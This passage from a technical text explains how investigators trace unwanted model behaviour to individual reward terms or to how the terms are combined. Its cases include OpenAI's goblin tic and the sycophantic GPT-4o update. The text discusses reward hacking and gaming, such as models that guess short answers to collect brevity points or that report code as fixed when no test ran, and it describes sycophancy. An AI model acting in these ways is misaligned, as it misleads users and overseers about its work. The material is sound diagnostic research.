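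Training several outputs is harder than training one. In MacGlashan and colleagues' experiments, a simple version of their algorithm performed significantly worse than the original, and they had to change how it chose between two competing critics and how it combined conflicting gradients. For a language model that has finished training, an investigator can avoid this risk by fitting a separate critic to logged responses and their term scores, which leaves the policy unchanged. At a few important points, the investigator can instead have the model complete the same unfinished text many times and average each term's scores, which requires no critic. These averages can also be used to test the critic's predictions.

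## Testing whether a single term rewards the unwanted behaviour

A term with a large effective weight strongly influences training, but it may be unrelated to the behaviour under investigation. To check, an investigator compares each term's scores for responses that show the behaviour with its scores for responses that don't.

### Scoring responses with each term separately

The investigator first needs to define the behaviour so that it can be counted, such as "contains the word 'goblin'" or "reports a fix although no test ran". A label like "overfamiliar" is hard to count. If a language model does the labelling, people should check a sample of its labels.

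The next step is to collect several responses to each prompt, some with the behaviour and some without. Logs from GRPO training already contain such groups. Each term $k$ scores every response, and for each prompt $x$ the investigator subtracts the average score of the responses without the behaviour from the average score of those with it:

$$d_k(x) = \bar r_k(x, \text{with}) - \bar r_k(x, \text{without})$$

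Comparing responses to the same prompt removes both differences in topic and each preference model's arbitrary offset for that prompt. The average of $d_k$ over $N$ prompts has a 95 per cent interval of about $\pm 1.96\,s/\sqrt{N}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of $d_k$ across prompts. $N$ is the number of prompts, not responses, because responses to one prompt tend to resemble each other. When a team tests many terms, some differences will look significant by chance, so the Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests.

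Suppose a team examines the coding assistant's false "fixed" messages on 200 prompts. For each reward term $k$, the team measures the difference in score between a false message and an honest one. Because the reward is a weighted sum with a KL penalty, multiplying this difference by $w_k/\beta$, where $w_k$ is the term's weight and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient, gives the term's approximate contribution to the log-odds of a false message.

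| Term | Average difference (95% interval) | $w_k/\beta$ | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model | 0.30 (0.13 to 0.47) | 4 | +1.2 |
| Style model | 0.05 (−0.12 to 0.22) | 4 | +0.2 |
| Brevity rule | 0.10 (0.06 to 0.14) | 10 | +1.0 |

The brevity rule's raw difference is a third of the helpfulness model's, but its effect is almost the same. The style model's interval includes zero, but its upper end would add 0.9 to the log-odds, so this test has not ruled it out.

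### Editing a response to change only the behaviour

The false messages may also be shorter or better written than the honest ones, and a term may respond to those differences instead. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines a trait's effect as the average change in score when the trait changes and everything else in the response stays the same. It estimates this effect by having a language model rewrite each response to change only that trait.

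Rewriters also change things they should leave alone. To show this, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Neither rewrite has typos, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero.

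Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that has the trait and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ for one that lacks it. For a response that starts with the trait, the estimate is

$$R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

Reber and colleagues prove that averaging these differences gives the right answer, assuming that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their effect on the score simply adds to the trait's effect. Flattery may violate the first assumption, since a rewriter usually adds words to insert a compliment and cuts words to remove one. An investigator should therefore compare the lengths of the edited versions.

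The correction can change conclusions about real preference models. Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length with double rewrites than with unedited responses, and suggest that reported length biases may come mainly from the simpler comparison. But Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality preference models.

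A stricter version of the test adds the trait to a low-scoring response and removes it from a high-scoring one. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, applied it to explanations that language models gave for a preference model's scores. Across three preference models, 35 to 38 per cent of GPT-4o's explanations passed in both directions. The researchers' best explainer, trained on the results of such tests, reached 48 per cent. Some failures may come from poorly rewritten responses, but a plausible explanation for a high score still needs testing before anyone acts on it.

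If a difference in the term's score between unedited responses disappears after editing, the term does not respond to the behaviour itself. GRPO may still have reinforced the behaviour because it often accompanies a trait that the term does reward. The investigator then has to find that trait.

A term can also reward a behaviour that people want. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewrites to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness to responses, and collected human judgements on 100 pairs for each trait. The models tested chose the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time, yet the preference models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 per cent of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time,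 compared with about 50 per cent for people, which matters when an AI judge supplies one of the reward terms.

### OpenAI's goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a single reward. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

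These figures show that something changed around the time of the release, but not that training caused it, since users might have started asking about different things. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming and returned to the matter only after GPT-5.4, when the creatures became much more common.

The second analysis found that the habit clustered among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, a setting that told the model to be playful and to acknowledge the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin", so the rate of mentions per response was about 78 times as high with the personality as without it. A general fashion for goblins on the internet would not produce this concentration, but the personality's instructions could, even without a reward for mentioning goblins. People who choose a nerdy assistant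 may also talk more about fantasy games, and a third of the mentions came from responses without the personality.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets.

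This is the most direct evidence in the investigation, because it compares the suspected term's scores on responses to the same problems. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the differences. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2 per cent is 21, with 16 positive. If each dataset were equally likely to be positive or negative, 16 or more out of 21 would be positive about 1.3 per cent of the time. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely to arise by chance, although choosing the most striking of several rewards weakens the result somewhat.

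The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the goblins themselves or a more playful style throughout those outputs, which it was meant to encourage. An edit test could easily separate the two explanations by replacing "a little goblin in your code" with "a little glitch in your code" and scoring both versions. Under either explanation, the reward favoured outputs with goblins, so training on it encouraged more of them.

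OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so it did not directly explain goblin mentions elsewhere. To check whether the habit had spread, the researchers tracked mentions with and without the instructions during training, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training, which fits other evidence that trained behaviour can spread beyond the setting where it was trained. A different reward that applied in both conditions could also have produced the parallel rise, though this is less likely because only the Nerdy reward stood out in the audit. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would have been a more decisive test.

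The habit could also spread through reused data. OpenAI uses some of the responses that a model writes during reinforcement learning for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Once such examples are in the data, a later model can learn the habit without being rewarded for it. The search establishes that the habit could spread this way, but not how much of it did.

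OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. The drop confirms that the personality's instructions had been prompting the mentions, but it is weak evidence about training because the model had not changed. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data containing the creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. When employees noticed the goblins in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

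GPT-5.5's behaviour is strong evidence that the habit no longer depended on the personality setting. It does not show whether the reward or the reused data mattered more, since both were still in place when training began. OpenAI removed both together, so a later fall in goblin mentions would not show which mattered more either.

### Searching a preference model for unknown flaws

OpenAI knew which words to look for, but an investigator who doesn't can search the preference model itself. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open preference models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary had about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

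Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. One put variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top and slurs and violent words at the bottom. The other ranked "freedom" first and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. The second model also scored "homosexuals" lower than nearly every other token, and the first put "blacks" near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected responses in the training data, so a model may learn to give the words themselves low scores. Many of the models also scored common words higher than rare ones, even after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were.

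The search covers every one-token answer, so it doesn't depend on anyone guessing the flaw in advance. But people rarely ask for one-word answers, and a low score for a word on its own may not carry over to a full response that contains it. Each token with an extreme score is therefore a candidate for an edit test.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) searches for flaws in how a preference model scores longer responses. A language model looks at sampled responses and their scores, then proposes traits that the preference model may reward. The system tests each trait on pairs of responses edited to differ in that trait, keeps the most promising traits and generates variations on them. A trait counts as a bias if adding it raises the preference model's score but makes a separate AI judge like the response less. Three language models do the final rewriting,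 so that one rewriter's quirks are less likely to produce a false result.

The method was applied to Skywork-V2-8B, which led a prominent benchmark for preference models at the time. The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases, of which 10 passed significance tests on new prompts for both the preference model and the judge. On political questions, the model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. On questions about invented events, adding subtle false details raised the score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the altered answer only 15.6 per cent of the time. A few of the ten are debatable, such as a preference for suggesting a mental health professional to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory, so people still need to decide which biases are faults.

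The data used to train a preference model can also reveal flaws. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analysed seven preference datasets with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input using a few features from a learned list. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and took the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. The autoencoder learned 32 features of these differences, about four of which were active for a typical pair. A language model then described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

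In data from LMArena, a site where visitors vote between chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered the chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. In Anthropic's public dataset, complying with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing them lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. A developer who merges the two datasets therefore trains on conflicting preferences about refusals. Across the datasets, the features captured on average 67 per cent of the improvement over chance that an ordinary preference model achieved, leaving roughly a third undescribed. The features are also only correlated with people's choices, and Movva and colleagues recommend them as a starting point for closer study. The 2025 paper *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* applied a similar network inside the preference model and found features for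 content such as mathematical reasoning and ethical considerations.

Another method is to try to imitate a preference model with a formula. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, trained policies using simple measurable features as rewards and checked whether a strong preference model's score also rose. With length as the only reward, that score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily. Multiplying length by a repetition penalty and a measure of relevance to the question largely prevented the fall. Length therefore raised the preference model's score only while the extra text was relevant and not repetitive, which a single edit test on early responses would not have revealed.

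### When preference models for the same target disagree

If several preference models trained on the same data give a response very different scores, the data have not determined how good that response is, which suggests that at least some of the scores are guesses. To measure this disagreement, an investigator should compare how much each model's score changes between two responses to the same prompt, rather than the raw scores, because each model may add its own offset to every score.

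Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used this idea to protect training. They trained five preference models on the same data with different random seeds. One version of the reward took the lowest of the five scores. Another subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the average:

$$R = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} R_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_5)$$

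Suppose one model scores a response 3 and the other four score it 0, while all five score a second response 0.5. The plain average ranks the first response higher, 0.6 to 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first response falls to −0.12 and the second stays at 0.5.

Coste and colleagues judged the results with a larger "gold" model, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had done, and in some experiments mislabelled 25 per cent of the training comparisons. When they sampled many responses and kept the one with the highest reward, both cautious rewards prevented overoptimisation. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rewards prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty. Without an ensemble, preventing overoptimisation required a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

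Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with human preference data. They trained 25 preference models for each task and model size, using five versions of the base model, each pretrained with a different random seed. The models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Yet when two models with different base versions scored the same 16 responses, they gave the top score to different responses more than half the time. Disagreement also grew as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from the data, so a team that checks agreement only at the start of training can miss it.

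Ensembles of reward models helped, especially when their members had different base versions, but all the members shared some errors. In a test of helpful dialogue, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected responses in the data contained lists. After training with either the ensemble or any of three individual members, about half of the policy's responses did. In another task, ensemble training doubled the length of summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models extrapolated in the same wrong way once the policy had moved far from the data.

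*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes mathematically how the independent errors of an ensemble's members average out as the ensemble grows, and how the resulting policy approaches the one that is best for their mean score. If the members share a bias, the mean has it too, and adding members does not remove it. The base model is one possible source of shared bias, as the title of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) states. Agreement among reward models is therefore weak evidence that a score is right, particularly when they share a base model or training data. The list example also shows that a preference model can reward a habit that appears equally often in preferred and rejected responses, so balanced data don't show that the model is unbiased.

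### When no term favours the behaviour

If every term passes the tests but the behaviour still grew during training, the tests may have been too imprecise. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent of responses increases the log-odds by about 1.65. If $w_k/\beta$ is 4, a term would need an average score difference of about 0.41 to produce that rise alone. An interval for the difference of −0.05 to 0.10 makes the term an unlikely sole cause, while an interval of −0.3 to 0.6 leaves the question open. This calculation assumes a weighted sum, a policy near its optimum and a similar effect on every prompt. Without a KL penalty, no such threshold exists, because even a tiny difference can build up over many updates.

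The investigator may also have tested the wrong prompts. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy measured how much adding a list changed Skywork-V2-8B's scores. The effect was 0.02 ± 0.14 on a broad mixture of prompts, but 2.30 ± 0.28 on requests for how-to guides. A team that used only the broad mixture would have concluded that the term didn't reward lists, even though it strongly rewards them in one common kind of request. The goblin audit could have failed in the same way if it had left out the tasks with Nerdy instructions. The best prompts to test are therefore those on which the behaviour grew most during training, along with any special instructions used at the time.

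By the end of training, nearly every response may show the behaviour, leaving few without it for a natural comparison. Responses from checkpoints where the behaviour was still spreading are more informative, provided the team scores them with the versions of the reward terms in use at that time. In Kim and Seo's results, longer answers raised the score early in training and lowered it afterwards, so later responses can be misleading.

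Before trusting a null result, the investigator should check that the same procedure can detect a known bias. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested the trait-proposing part of their search this way, by adding artificial bonuses for features such as bulleted lists. This part detected the bonuses most reliably when the feature was common but far from universal. If the procedure detects a planted bonus about as large as the one needed to explain the behaviour's growth, but finds no bonus for the behaviour itself on the relevant prompts and checkpoints, then probably no single term rewards that behaviour directly.

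## Recognising when the combination is at fault

If no single term rewards the unwanted behaviour, the next step is to check how the terms combine. The best-known suspected case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within a few days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The updated model flattered its users. According to OpenAI, it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, which had each looked beneficial when the company tested them separately. One change added a reward term based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

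OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from earlier that week, had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later explanation resembles the business-plan example, in which adding a user-feedback model and lowering the primary model's weight had a far larger effect together than either had alone.

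OpenAI's evaluations did not detect the problem. Offline tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test liked it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The users' response was weak evidence, because the A/B test measured the same kind of rating that the new reward term rewarded.

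Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave a later account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI's teams found a simpler cause, namely that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. They also report that the late-March version that OpenAI restored was itself sycophantic. If the ratings term was new in April, as OpenAI's post states, it cannot explain the sycophancy of the March version.

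Neither account mentions retraining the model without the ratings term or with a smaller weight on it. The term may have been faulty, its weight may have been too high, or the other changes may have mattered more. Controlled experiments on smaller models give clearer evidence of what a bad combination can do.

### Two rewards and three actions

The simplified training model of Li and colleagues has a more general version, in which a single response can earn both rewards. The primary reward, such as correctness, and the auxiliary reward, such as brevity, are each worth 0 or 1. The policy chooses among three actions. A useless action earns neither reward. A short action always earns the brevity reward and is also correct with probability $\eta$. A careful action is both correct and brief with probability $\eta$. Otherwise it is long, and it is then correct with probability $\rho$.

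The table gives the results for $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, assuming the designers really value correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1.

| | Short action | Careful action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and brief | 10% | 10% |
| Brief only | 90% | 0% |
| Correct only | 0% | 81% |
| Neither | 0% | 9% |
| Average sum of the two rewards | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Average true reward | 0.19 | 0.83 |

The careful action is correct 91 per cent of the time and the short one 10 per cent, yet the short action has the higher sum. Both actions earn the two rewards together equally often, so those cases cancel. In the remaining cases the short action earns one reward for certain, while the careful action earns one only with probability $\rho$. For any aggregation rule $f$ that treats the two rewards alike, the short action's lead is

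$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big]$$

which is 0.09 in the example.

Theorem 1 assumes that $f$ is symmetric, that one reward is worth more than none, that two are worth at least as much as one, and that $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1. Under these assumptions, if every GRPO update equals its average, the probability of the short action tends to 1 from any starting policy that gives all three actions nonzero probability.

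The proof follows each action's logit, the number that a network turns into a probability. If action $j$ has probability $\pi_j$ and average advantage $m_j$, an update with step size $\alpha$ changes its logit by

$$\Delta\theta_j = \alpha\,\pi_j\,m_j$$

If the rest of the group is fixed, raising a response's reward never lowers its advantage. The short action therefore has a higher average advantage than the careful one at every policy, and the useless action's average advantage is never higher than either of theirs. Advantages average to zero over the policy, so the short action's is positive and the useless action's is negative. The short action becomes more and more likely relative to the useless one, until the useless one disappears. Once only two actions are left, the zero average makes the short action's advantage positive and the careful one's negative, so the short action takes over.

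The careful action can still gain at first, because a common action's logit moves faster than a rare one's. Li and colleagues started one calculation with 50 per cent useless, 5 per cent short and 45 per cent careful actions. At first the careful action became more common and the true reward rose, so a team that stopped then would have seen only the improvement. The short action later took over, passing 99 per cent after about 10,000 updates, and the true reward fell towards 0.19.

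This result is a fault only if the designers value correctness enough relative to brevity. If their true weights are $w_P$ for correctness and $w_A$ for brevity, the careful action is better exactly when $\rho\,w_P > w_A$. Designers who valued the two equally would want the short action. The model also holds $\rho$ fixed, whereas a real network can get better at careful reasoning during training.

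The theorem doesn't cover unequal weights, the minimum rule (which gives no reward for brevity alone) or MO-GRPO, which standardises each term separately. For MO-GRPO, Li and colleagues calculated that with $\rho = 0.9$ and groups of eight, the careful action is safe from takeover only when $\eta$ is above 0.18, and even then only from some starting policies.

### Training for brevity and for negative answers

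To test whether real models behave this way, Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. One auxiliary reward gave a point for any response under 200 tokens. The other gave a point for any negative final answer, although only about 5 per cent of the problems have a negative correct answer. The table shows the percentage of correct responses to new problems after 500 training steps.

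| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 6.8 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Correctness only | 31.0 | 50.3 | 31.0 | 50.3 |
| Equal-weight sum | 11.9 | 20.7 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 auxiliary | 15.5 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 49.2 |
| Minimum | 12.5 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 3.7 |
| Lagrangian | 12.7 | 20.6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
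| MO-GRPO | 13.7 | 20.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

With the brevity reward, nearly all these combinations produced a bare answer template, about nine tokens long, containing a guessed number. The models trained on correctness alone wrote more than 300 tokens on average.

The guessing models look like an improvement over the untrained models. The untrained models' responses averaged 479 and 497 tokens with a limit of 512, so the limit probably cut many of them off before they reached an answer. The failure shows up only when the guessing models are compared with models trained on correctness alone, which a team that always used the composite reward would never have trained.

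The Lagrangian rule adds the auxiliary reward with a weight that rises while fewer than half of the responses earn it and falls once more than half do. In these runs, the weight dropped to zero within about twenty steps of that point. The models then trained on correctness alone, but their accuracy did not recover. Once a model has stopped writing out its reasoning, GRPO has hardly any reasoned answers to reinforce.

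Some runs departed from the pattern. In the negative-answer runs, the 0.9/0.1 sum kept the 4B model at 49.2 per cent, close to the correctness-only result, and only 4 per cent of its answers were negative. The same weights ruined the 1.7B model, which gave negative answers almost every time. The minimum rule instead ruined the 4B model and stalled the 1.7B model at 21.5 per cent. A strong KL penalty prevented the takeover, but the models also learned almost nothing.

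Results also varied among larger models and other model families. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, trained on the equal-weight sum with negative answers, matched the correctness-only model for most of the run, but its accuracy then fell to 4.4 per cent, against 70.8 per cent for the correctness-only model. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the equal-weight sum and had to answer in under 128 tokens, it learned to fit its reasoning into the limit instead of guessing. Well over half of its answers were still correct, though fewer than the 76.6 per cent it reached with correctness alone.

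The failure also occurs in programming. Li and colleagues trained the 4B model to write programs, with one reward for passing all tests and another for running in under 60 milliseconds. Training on the equal-weight sum of the two rewards lowered the chance of solving a problem within four attempts from 46 per cent to 35 per cent, while training on the correctness reward alone raised it to 59 per cent.

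### A rising reward with falling accuracy

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) observed a similar collapse with three equally weighted reward terms. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 mathematics problems with GRPO. The accuracy term gave one point for a correct answer, and the format term gave one point for a reasoning block followed by an answer block. The length term gave one point for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and fell to zero at the maximum length of 3,000.

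Between steps 35 and 40, the average composite reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. Responses became much shorter, and well-formatted wrong answers soon dominated. Once nearly every response in a group is short, well formatted and wrong, GRPO rarely has a correct one to reinforce, which Yuan and colleagues call shortcut lock-in.

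On three sets of competition and textbook problems, the model's average accuracy fell from 55.9 to 37.5 per cent after training. On AIME, the hardest set, it fell from 26.0 to 6.8 per cent. The same rewards and weights raised the average accuracy of a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, from 8.5 to 15.9 per cent. These are single runs, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain.

The training algorithm also mattered. With GDPO, which standardises each reward term before adding them together, the same equal weights gave Qwen3-4B an average accuracy of 52.5 per cent. Its format and length scores were lower, so the three scores added up to 2.25, compared with 2.26 under GRPO. A team comparing only the composite rewards would have missed a difference of 15 percentage points in accuracy.

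### Scoring a known good policy

Both papers call the failures they report aggregation-induced, but the term covers two problems that need different fixes. Sometimes the composite reward scores the bad policy above the good one, so training that maximises the reward more effectively will not help. In other cases the reward scores the good policy higher, but training never reaches that policy. Yuan and colleagues mainly diagnose this second problem. They write the scores for accuracy, format and length as a profile, in which [1,1,1] earns 3 points and the shortcut [0,1,1], which fails on accuracy, earns 2.

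An investigator can tell the two problems apart by scoring a known good policy and the trained model with the composite reward and comparing their scores. The good policy can be an earlier checkpoint, a previous release or a model trained on the primary reward alone. Both policies should answer a sample of the training prompts under the original instructions and length limit, and the original reward code should score every response. If training included a KL penalty, the investigator subtracts each policy's penalty from its score.

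Li and colleagues report enough to run this test, since the rates of correct, short and negative answers are sufficient for a weighted sum. The table compares each trained model with the correctness-only model of the same size.

| Setting | Equal-weight sum: model trained on it | Equal-weight sum: correctness-only model | 0.9/0.1 sum: model trained on it | 0.9/0.1 sum: correctness-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
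| Brevity, 1.7B | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Brevity, 4B | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Negative answers, 1.7B | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Negative answers, 4B | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The equal-weight sum gives the collapsed model the higher score in every setting, so the reward needs to change. The 0.9/0.1 sum gives the correctness-only model the higher score in the three settings where training collapsed, so training there ended with a policy that scores lower on the reward it was optimising. One reason is that GRPO's standardisation can cancel a small weight. In the last row, the two scores differ by less than the measurement noise, as expected for a run that did not collapse.

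If the good policy scores higher and the same network can represent both policies, the trained model is certainly not the best available policy by that reward. A higher score for the bad policy is less conclusive, because some other good policy might still beat it.

The minimum rule for brevity on the 4B model, for example, does not give its highest reward to guessing. Its average reward is the proportion of responses that are both correct and brief. The model trained on it, which guesses, scores 0.21. Li and colleagues also trained a model with a rule that counts brevity only when the answer is correct, and that model scores 0.33 under the minimum rule. The reward appears to favour guessing only when the guessing model is compared with the correctness-only model, which scores 0.12.

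Under the equal-weight sum, a model that reasoned in the same way but always stopped to guess before 200 tokens would earn every brevity point and be right at least 33 per cent of the time. It would score at least 0.67, compared with 0.60 for the model that only guesses. So the equal-weight sum rewards guessing more than long, careful answers, but training also did not find the better policy of reasoning briefly. The Llama model that learned to reason within 128 tokens found roughly this policy.

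Yuan and colleagues' benchmark results also depend on the choice of good policy. They tested fixed weights and two ways of adapting the weights during training. DRBO-delta raises the weight of terms that have recently improved, and their own method, AMRP, raises the weight of terms that are low, unstable or no longer improving.

| Qwen3-4B model | Accuracy | Format | Length | Sum, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
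| Untrained | 55.9% | 25.6% | 56.4% | 1.38 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 2.26 |
| DRBO-delta | 51.2% | 95.6% | 95.5% | 2.42 |
| AMRP | 60.7% | 70.2% | 69.3% | 2.00 |

AMRP's model is the most accurate, but the equal-weight sum scores it below the model trained with fixed weights, so by this comparison the reward is at fault for undervaluing accuracy. DRBO-delta's model does better than the fixed-weight model on all three averages, so by the earlier dominance test no positive weights make the fixed-weight model optimal. On this comparison, training fell short because it failed to find a policy that is better on every term. The two diagnoses can both be right, but the benchmark problems differ from the training problems, so scores on training prompts would be firmer evidence for either.

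These results also show why an ideal profile cannot replace a real policy in the test. The profile [1,1,1] always outscores [0,1,1], but a model may not be able to produce [1,1,1] on a hard problem. Suppose careful reasoning reaches a correct, well-formatted answer within 2,800 tokens 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise runs into the 3,000-token limit and earns nothing. It averages 1.8 points, while a short, well-formatted guess earns 2 points even if it is never right. Guessing therefore gets the higher average composite reward, although a correct answer outscores a wrong one whenever the other scores are equal.

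An investigator should repeat the comparison separately for easy and hard prompts, because the good policy can earn a higher average reward over all prompts even when guessing earns more on the hard ones.

### Is it only a wrong weight?

Someone could object that if a weighted sum scores the bad policy higher, the developers chose the wrong weights. This is true for Li and colleagues' models. On the 1.7B model, the correctness-only policy was right about 19 percentage points more often than the guessing policy, but the guessing policy was brief about 89 points more often. The guessing policy therefore scores higher whenever brevity's weight is more than 0.22 times that of correctness. On the 4B model, the threshold is 0.37.

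The same calculation works for three terms. If format and length have equal weights, AMRP's model has a higher weighted sum than the fixed-weight model only when accuracy's weight is more than 2.1 times each of theirs. When Yuan and colleagues fixed accuracy's weight at twice each of the others, average accuracy rose from 37.5 to 45.9 per cent, still ten points below the untrained model.

Verma's *What Broke & Why* takes the opposite view, that the structure of the sum is at fault and changing the weights only moves the problem. The book's search agent was rewarded for correctness and for basing answers on retrieved text, and penalised for excessive tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. Between about steps 500 and 1,000, the proportion of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent, while the reward reached about 0.50.

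A summed reward lets a model earn the easy terms without a correct answer, but how serious this weakness is depends on the weights. If the other terms are bounded, a large enough weight on correctness will make the sum favour the more accurate of two policies. Scoring the step-500 checkpoint with the original reward would show whether the weights favoured the later, less accurate agent. An earlier checkpoint is also the natural comparison here because training on correctness alone collapsed too.

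A stronger reply to the objection is that the right weight may differ from prompt to prompt. For a weighted sum to favour the careful action, brevity's weight must stay below $\rho$ times correctness's weight, the same limit as under Dr. GRPO. That limit is 0.9 times correctness's weight on a prompt where careful reasoning succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but only 0.05 times where it succeeds 5 per cent of the time. Developers who want brevity only as a tie-breaker between equally accurate policies cannot get that from one fixed weight across prompts of every difficulty.

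This problem doesn't arise for developers who really value correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, because the weighted sum ranks every policy as they would. But the 1.7B model scored 0.24 when trained on that sum and 0.29 when trained on correctness alone. The weights are right by assumption here, so the objection cannot explain the lower score.

A separate objection to the negative-answer experiments is that the auxiliary term is itself faulty. On a problem whose answer is 4, it gives a point to −4 and nothing to 4. Li and colleagues describe it as a loophole in the grader, and comparing its scores for correct and incorrect answers would expose the fault. The obvious repair is to remove the term. The experiments show how much damage a faulty term can do at different weights, but they are weak evidence that sound terms can combine badly.

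The brevity experiments are better evidence, because the brevity term measures length correctly and short correct solutions exist. Anyone who objects that a nine-token guess should not earn the brevity point is asking for brevity to count only when the answer is right, which is a requirement on how the terms combine.

OpenAI's ratings term lies between these two cases. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings carry useful information, but they also sometimes favour agreeable answers. That bias might be harmless when the term has a small weight but could dominate as the weight grows. If Hill and Valentino-DeVries' account is right, OpenAI could have reduced the flattery by lowering the weight or by correcting the ratings for agreeableness.

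## Separating the terms by retraining and reweighting

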